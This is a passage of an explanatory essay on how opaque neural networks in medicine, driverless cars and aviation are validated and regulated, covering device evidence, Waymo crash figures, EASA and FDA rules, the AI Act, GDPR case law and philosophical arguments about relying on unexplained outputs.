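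Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps can warn of individual errors. For each image, they calculated how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest and added this number to an error detector that already used the network's confidence. This never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. For one network, it lowered the AUC in Hanoi, because concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

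In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half in which the network was most confident reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. The heatmaps had passed the test with random weights described earlier, so they depended on what the networks had learned. Researchers can therefore use heatmaps to look for shortcuts across many images, but a hospital deciding which diagnoses to double-check should start with the network's confidence.

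### Networks that differ only in their random numbers

Two networks with the same design, training data and test score can behave differently at a new hospital. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the test set but have learned different things.

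For example, suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every training and test example, and the right answer is their shared value. The formulas y = x1 and y = x2 both get every test example right. But if a faulty sensor changes the input to (1, 0), the first formula outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Both fit the training data equally well, so which one the network learns may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

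D'Amour and colleagues showed this with a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The versions performed similarly on photographs from the camera types used in training. On photographs from a new camera type, their AUCs varied significantly more, even after allowing for the smaller test set (287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test). The predicted probabilities of two versions were about equally accurate for the familiar cameras but differed markedly in accuracy for the new one.

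The effect was easier to measure on ordinary photographs. Fifty versions of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A version's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images. The evidence was weaker for a network that diagnoses skin conditions. Accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for one of the four skin types tested, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

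This matters when a manufacturer retrains a network. A hospital that tested the old version on its own cameras cannot assume that a new version with the same test score will work as well there. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a network under conditions expected in use, such as a new camera. These tests cover only the conditions their designers thought to include, but they let the manufacturer choose the version that does best under those conditions, often without losing accuracy on the standard test.

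### The evidence behind authorised medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices that companies may sell, though it warns that the list is incomplete. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. According to IntuitionLabs' *fda ai medical device authorization pathways*, 96.2% of the devices came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

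Few of these devices have public evidence that they help patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Three trials mainly measured something that patients experience directly, such as survival or serious illness. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

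The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any trial not linked there. Not every device needs such a trial. If software only makes scans sharper, a comparison of image quality may be enough. But a company that sells a network to detect cancer should be able to show that doctors who use it find more cancers that need treatment.

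Studies of accuracy are more common, but most use past cases. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 devices in which only 8% of investigations were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the cases. Only 2% were randomised trials. There is no comparable figure for tests at outside hospitals, but *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* describes such tests as uncommon.

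*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts the devices, out of the same 903, that companies had recalled by August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but part of this gap probably has other causes. For instance, companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. Ren and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for such differences, gives a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. Both estimates are very uncertain. Clinical studies may still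 prevent recalls, but the effect is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

A low recall rate is also weak evidence that a network is accurate. The most common problems among recalled devices concerned how people used them, followed by software faults and unexpected outputs. Users can notice a program that crashes or displays the wrong patient's scan, but they may never notice that a network misses one tumour in ten, because each missed tumour looks like an ordinary negative result. Finding such errors requires following patients and comparing the network's outputs with later diagnoses.

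Models can perform poorly when researchers check them. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals of patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, which is simpler than a deep network, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

### Simulated diagnosis

Some of the most impressive medical results come from systems unlike those on the FDA's list, which in September 2026 included no device that uses generative AI or a language model. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal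 of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

These differences are large enough to suggest that the system is much better than generalists at reasoning from written medical information. But in a written case, someone has already done part of the doctor's work. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it misleadingly or be unable to speak. Doctors also examine patients, notice when they suddenly get worse and begin treatment before all the test results are back.

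The choice of cases also affects the results. Journals publish hard cases because their answers are unusual, which favours a system that readily suggests rare diseases. In an ordinary clinic, such a system could lead to many unnecessary tests. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half the patients have the disease, 95% of those it flags have it, but if only one in 100 has the disease, that figure falls to 15%. The emergency cases partly answer this objection, but they were still simulations.

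Studies of doctors working with AI also seldom measure whether patients benefit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported favourable results. Most measured short-term performance on a task, and only four of the 26 studies about treatment decisions measured effects on patients' health. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing systems on consecutive patients in real care, so that researchers cannot select the cases. Testing MAI-DxO this way would show whether its advantage in simulations leads to earlier treatment or fewer deaths.

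### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are easier to notice than wrong diagnoses, so companies can validate driverless cars partly by counting crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has published an analysis of 271 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the main result, that the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, adds that the reduction was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

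Analysts get the figure of 841 by multiplying a human crash rate by the distance Waymo drove and subtracting the crashes its cars were in. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about 185. With that many crashes, chance has little effect on the result. The human crash rate is a bigger source of uncertainty because Waymo cannot observe it on its own trips. Analysts have to estimate it for similar roads and correct for minor crashes that people do not report to the police.

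The estimate of the human crash rate would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If the true rate were half the estimate, human drivers would have had about 513 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be 64%. How Waymo compares with a careful driver is less clear, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a sober, attentive driver has fewer crashes than that average.

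Waymo did this analysis itself, so an outside check is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published one in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the IIHS figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Both analyses found a large reduction, but they cover different distances and may count different kinds of crash, so the gap between the IIHS's 68% and Waymo's 82% doesn't show that Waymo exaggerated.

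Hughes (2026) is more sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, pointing out that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. An average over several cities can also hide a poor result in one of them. Carscoops singles out Austin in its headline, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

### Deaths and freeways

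The record is much less informative about deaths, because they are rare. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so average driving over Waymo's distance would cause about three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash, the rule of three would only put their rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely under the national average. Showing that the rate is less than half the average would take about 500 million miles without a death. The average is also a rough comparison, since it includes fast rural roads where crashes are more often fatal.

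Serious crashes provide more data than fatal ones. The reduction reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) probably means fewer deaths too, since most things that prevent serious crashes also prevent fatal ones. But software may fail in rare ways that human drivers do not, and these failures could be unusually severe.

Crash counts can miss driving failures that don't cause a collision. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after several of them entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that no car hit anything, so the incident would not add to its count of injury crashes. The company then paused driverless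 freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars were still driving on city streets a week later.

A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still handle one situation badly, so the suspension is consistent with the 82% figure. But the suspension shows why an average over all roads is not enough to validate the cars for freeways, where speeds are higher and a wrong turn into a work zone can kill several people. Regulators would need separate figures for freeway driving, including near misses.

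Several cars also made the same mistake in the incident. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes, cars that run the same software may all fail when they meet the same unusual road layout. Their miles are therefore not the fully independent tests that the rule of three requires. A million miles on familiar streets may provide less evidence about unusual situations than a few hundred deliberately varied trips through construction zones.

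## Rules and arguments about relying on an unexplained output

A system has no crash record until it is in use, so regulators also have to decide what a company must show beforehand. The table compares the requirements of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU's AI Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

| Rules | Explanation | Proof about the network | Test results | Monitoring in use |
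|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance on machine learning | yes, as far as the use requires | optional | yes | yes |
| FDA rules for AI devices | no general duty | no | yes | mainly incident reports |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | enough to interpret the output | no | yes | yes |
| GDPR, fully automated decisions | yes, on request | no | not specifically | not specifically |

### Learning assurance in aviation

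Since nobody can trace requirements to a trained network's weights, EASA instead asks for what it calls learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the manufacturer must show that it found and corrected errors in the training process, that the network performs as required, and that the network continues to do so on new or slightly altered inputs. The evidence includes records of the data, tests on separate data, and a numerical limit on how badly the network may perform on new inputs.

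Existing methods can supply this evidence for modest requirements. Formulas that derive a limit on the error rate from a network's size are often useless because the limit exceeds 100%. Separate tests work better, since the rule of three gives a useful limit as long as the inputs the network receives in use resemble the test inputs.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system meets stricter requirements. Rules for large aircraft allow a failure with major effects about once per 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one about once per 10 million. Demonstrating the first rate takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 units running continuously could collect in about four months. Demonstrating the second would take the same 100 units 34 years. EASA will not initially accept neural networks in the two most critical classes of aircraft software, A and B. Bezzecchi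 and colleagues attribute this to little operating experience with networks and the lack of an accepted way to assure them at that level.

EASA also wants two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need to be able to trace the causes of a network's behaviour, while pilots and controllers need information they can understand in time to act on it. EASA mentions heatmaps as one option in its guidance, although they can fail to reflect what a network has learned. A network that nobody can fully understand can still be acceptable, but EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

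Proofs are another option. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a joint report on applying proof tools to a network that estimates a bearing's remaining life. The competition results showed that proof tools can handle small networks of this kind, so they can provide useful evidence if engineers can write down how the output should behave. As *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes, no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives, so a manufacturer still has to work out which evidence will satisfy the agency.

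The requirements are lighter when someone checks each output. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a company's AI tools may not need formal approval if the company fully and independently verifies what they produce. Under the proposal, if an engineer relies on an unchecked output for a safety-related task, the tool should need approval at a level that matches the risk. This distinction seems right, because a certificate showing that an output is correct makes the network's own reliability almost irrelevant.

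### The FAA's first case and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications instead of general guidance. One was a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A failure of the network would have only minor effects (class D), and the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the FAA did not relax the usual requirements for the network. The case shows that an opaque network can pass an aviation approval process, but only for a use where a mistake does little harm.

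Manufacturers want one standard that both agencies accept. EUROCAE and SAE International, which develop aviation standards, have been working on one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. Its first issue will cover only networks in class C or below that learn from labelled examples before use and do not change afterwards. It leaves out human factors, so it will not specify what explanations pilots need.

Progress on the standard has been slow. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

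The FAA has objected that the draft focuses more on how a company develops a network than on the finished network. It would prefer measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and its behaviour outside the intended conditions. This objection is persuasive because D'Amour and colleagues found differences between networks from the same training process, so good documentation of that process does not show how the installed network will behave.

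EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. In September, the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A guidance paper that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June goes further and considers operations with no human user present. Until the rules are final, EASA can approve early applications under special conditions.

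### Technical standards that recommend proofs

Two international standards go further than the regulators in recommending proofs. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles. Both recommend formal methods for high-risk systems, according to *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025). Companies must follow such standards only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

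Fink and colleagues describe the recommended procedure, in which a safety engineer first identifies a danger, such as overheating. A control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, for example a maximum temperature of 60°C. A specialist then translates the limit into a formula that a proof tool accepts. The three often have to repeat these steps because people from different fields understand words like "stable" differently.

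This procedure suits a cooling tower controller, where a formula can define which temperatures are dangerous. It does not help with recognising tumours, because nobody has a formula that defines what a tumour looks like. Even where a formula exists, the network may be too large for the verification tools, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

### What the FDA asks for

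The FDA assesses whether a device is safe and effective for a stated use. Manufacturers have no general duty to explain individual outputs. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles recommending that manufacturers communicate a device's logic when that information is available.

The FDA mostly asks for evidence of performance. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that manufacturers describe their data and network, test on independent data, and report results separately for relevant groups of patients. The guidance also covers plans for monitoring performance after the sale. Such guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

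A company that intends to retrain its network can send the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes the future changes and the tests for each. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The plan should include stress tests as well as the original test.

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so such software is a device however well it explains its output.

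Hospitals and manufacturers can supply the test results the FDA wants, though few devices have evidence from registered trials. Baydili and colleagues ask for more, including independent tests at other sites, studies of how doctors work with the system, and monitoring once it is in use. They also argue that the evidence must fit the task, since a network that screens healthy people needs a different threshold from one that confirms a suspected disease. Their list of necessary evidence omits explanations, although they cite a framework that includes them.

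### The AI Act's duties and dates

In *AI Act*, the European Commission gives opacity as one reason for the law. If people cannot find out why a system made a decision, they may be unable to tell whether it treated someone unfairly, for example in a job application. The Act's high-risk uses include credit scoring, exam scoring, CV sorting, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.

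Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and logs, achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system after selling it. Article 13 requires that users can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can override it and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. None of these rules requires a mathematical proof about the network.

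Companies can meet the duties on testing and record-keeping with existing methods. Whether they can meet Article 13 depends on what "interpret" means. A calibrated network with good instructions is enough if a doctor only needs to know what a score of 80% means and how often such scores are right. If the doctor must know why the network gave that score, no current method can reliably explain it for a large network. The experiments with clinicians suggest that adding an explanation will not by itself ensure the oversight that Article 14 requires.

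These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national systems for assessing compliance were late. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The delay is 16 months for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and 12 months for products, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products, including most diagnostic software.

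The Act's requirements do not apply directly to most aircraft systems. Aviation law will instead adopt corresponding requirements, which EASA's rulemaking is meant to supply.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on a system from the list of high-risk uses. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A scan reader that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list, so a person who is refused a loan has a stronger claim to an explanation under this article than a patient with a wrong diagnosis.

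### The Court of Justice on automated credit decisions

The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a credit risk.

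The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand them. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

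That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. If a company tells an applicant that an income of €2,500 instead of €2,000 would have changed the result, it can check this by running the model once more with the higher income. Finding the smallest change that would alter the result can be hard, but the Court did not demand it. SHAP values seem riskier, because the Court wants the principles "actually applied", and a feature with a SHAP value near zero may still have affected the decision.

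The right usually does not apply when a person makes the final decision. But in 2023 the Court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient might argue the same about a network's output if the hospital's doctors always follow it, but that would extend the ruling well beyond the facts of that case.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

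The law leaves open whether a doctor is right to rely on an output nobody can explain. To compare the main arguments, suppose a network reads chest X-rays and gives no reasons. It was right for 95% of 10,000 test patients. The next patient, unlike anyone in the test, has had a lung removed. The empty side of the chest has since filled with fluid, as normally happens, and looks white on the X-ray. The network reports pneumonia with 97% confidence.

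The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would not use such a network if there were an equally accurate alternative that doctors could follow. Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that somebody adds to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about it. If it always matched the model, it could replace the model.
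2. In a high-stakes decision, a wrong explanation is dangerous because it can hide the model's mistakes.
3. For many such decisions, a model that people can understand from the start is just as accurate.
4. People should therefore use the understandable model.

The first premise is true of explanations meant to imitate the whole model, but a sufficient reason for a single output can be short and completely true. Rudin could correctly answer that such reasons are often too long to be useful and are hard to find for large networks.

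The argument also assumes that people notice mistakes when they can follow a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), through experiments in which people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better than others at predicting its output, but worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

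The evidence for the third premise is strongest for data in tables. Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. The model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than 130 factors. Rudin also argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is probably among them.

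This is less convincing for images. Rudin and colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so that a doctor can see which earlier case a suspicious area resembles. But the network calculates the resemblance from its internal numbers, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that two areas can be similar by this measure and look quite different to a person.

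For the patient with one lung, a network of this kind might show that it matched the white area to an earlier case of pneumonia. A doctor who knew about the operation could then reject the diagnosis. Whether this justifies using the interpretable network depends on how much less accurate it is. Suppose one patient in 100 is as unusual as this one, and the opaque network is wrong about half of them. Among 10,000 patients, an interpretable network could prevent at most 50 errors in this group. If it were three percentage points less accurate for everyone else, it would make about 300 additional errors. To avoid making more errors overall, it would have to be within about half a point of the opaque network's accuracy for those other patients. Rudin's conclusion is therefore sound where the two networks are equally accurate, but it doesn't justify accepting a large loss of accuracy.

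### Reliability without an explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long relied on things nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. The argument has three premises:

1. Doctors are justified in using a treatment with an unknown mechanism if good studies show that it works.
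2. Explanations in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, so they are weaker evidence than such studies.
3. Researchers can test a diagnostic network in the same way.

London concludes that doctors should rely on networks that have proved accurate for a particular use, and that requiring explanations could harm patients by ruling out more accurate systems.

Good evidence supports the second premise. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because these beats were associated with sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but when researchers compared two of them with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

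The third premise is true in principle, but nobody has run trials like those for a new drug on most devices on the market. The comparison with drugs is also limited because a pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a new scanner changes the network's input.

Knowing a mechanism is most useful for patients whom the trials left out. If doctors know that the kidneys remove a drug from the body, they have reason to lower the dose for someone with kidney disease, even if no such person took part in the trial. Doctors cannot reason this way about the patient with one lung, because nobody knows which features of the X-ray the network uses. London's argument does not support relying on the network for this patient either, since the tests established its accuracy only for people with two lungs.

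In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma use the theory of knowledge to reach a similar position. They argue that a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge, and the past successes and failures of similar methods. They also point out that explaining one algorithm with another only raises the question of why anyone should trust the second.

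Philosophers have long raised an objection to theories of this kind, known as the generality problem. How reliable a process is depends on the class of cases considered, and every case belongs to many classes. The network is right for 95% of chest X-rays but may be wrong for nearly all X-rays of people with one lung. An X-ray of a patient with one lung belongs to both classes. The narrower class is more relevant, but nobody has measured the network's reliability for it. Reliability therefore justifies an output only if someone can recognise when a patient falls outside the tested group. A hospital can list exclusions, such as earlier lung surgery, but only those somebody has thought of.

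Durán and Jongsma argue that justified trust in an output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it, and that even with a reliable system the doctor still has to consider what is best for the patient. Here that would include checking for a fever and looking at the medical history, which would probably reveal the mistake.

### Whether people are owed reasons

Some philosophers object that accuracy is not all that matters. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to defend their interests against institutions that make important decisions about them. To do this, they must know which rules applied and how their own situation led to the result. They cannot learn this from the fact that an institution is right 95% of the time.

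This argument is strong for credit decisions. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its records mix up the applicant with someone of the same name. Even if the model is very accurate and processed the false record correctly, the applicant can correct the mistake only after learning that the record affected the decision. Reasons also help people plan, for example by showing that paying off one debt would be enough to get the loan.

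One reply is that providing reasons may reduce accuracy, which harms other people. If a bank switches to a simpler model that wrongly refuses 50 more people in every 1,000, those 50 have a complaint too, even if each receives a clear explanation. But the conflict between accuracy and explanation is smaller than it first appears, because a bank can often keep its model and still tell applicants which data it used and which changes would have altered the decision.

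Patients also need reasons, so that they can take part in decisions about their treatment. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision Making* (2021) that opaque systems conflict with the ideal of a doctor and patient deciding together, because the doctor cannot tell the patient why the system recommends something. But a doctor can often give reasons that do not depend on the network's inner workings. The doctor could truthfully tell the patient with one lung that the network is usually right, that nobody has tested it on people with one lung, and that a blood test would help. The patient could then make an informed choice about antibiotics. An unfaithful heatmap would be less useful for that choice, even though it would look more like an explanation.

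### The charge of a double standard

People cannot always explain their own decisions either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. An experienced radiologist may likewise recognise pneumonia at a glance and find the reasons afterwards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often demand more explanation from algorithms than human decision-makers could provide. They might ask why, if a radiologist's good record is enough, a network's is not.

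*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends a double standard for some situations. One justification is that the same test result can be weaker evidence about a network than about a person. A radiologist who reads ordinary X-rays well has also studied anatomy and will almost certainly notice a missing lung, so a good record on ordinary X-rays is also evidence of how well the radiologist will read unusual ones. A network may have reached 95% accuracy by relying on patterns unrelated to anatomy, such as a hospital's markings, so its record does not provide that evidence.

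A network can also repeat a mistake on a larger scale than a radiologist can, as can software that runs in many cars. If one in 10,000 patients has only one lung and a network misreads all their X-rays, it will make the same mistake 1,000 times in 10 million X-rays, whereas a colleague may catch one radiologist's mistake. A hospital can also ask a radiologist about a surprising diagnosis and learn something new, even if the radiologist's account of the original reasoning is unreliable.

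These are differences in the available evidence, so they do not justify permanently holding machines to a higher standard. In some ways a network is easier to examine than a person. Researchers can run it on the same X-ray a thousand times and cover the white area to see whether the diagnosis changes, whereas a radiologist would remember the image. Hospitals also rarely test their radiologists on thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses before relying on them. If a network made no mistakes on X-rays of 300 people with one lung, researchers could be 95% confident that its error rate for such patients was below 1%. If radiologists did worse on the same X-rays, the lack of an explanation for the network's output would be a poor reason to prefer their diagnosis.
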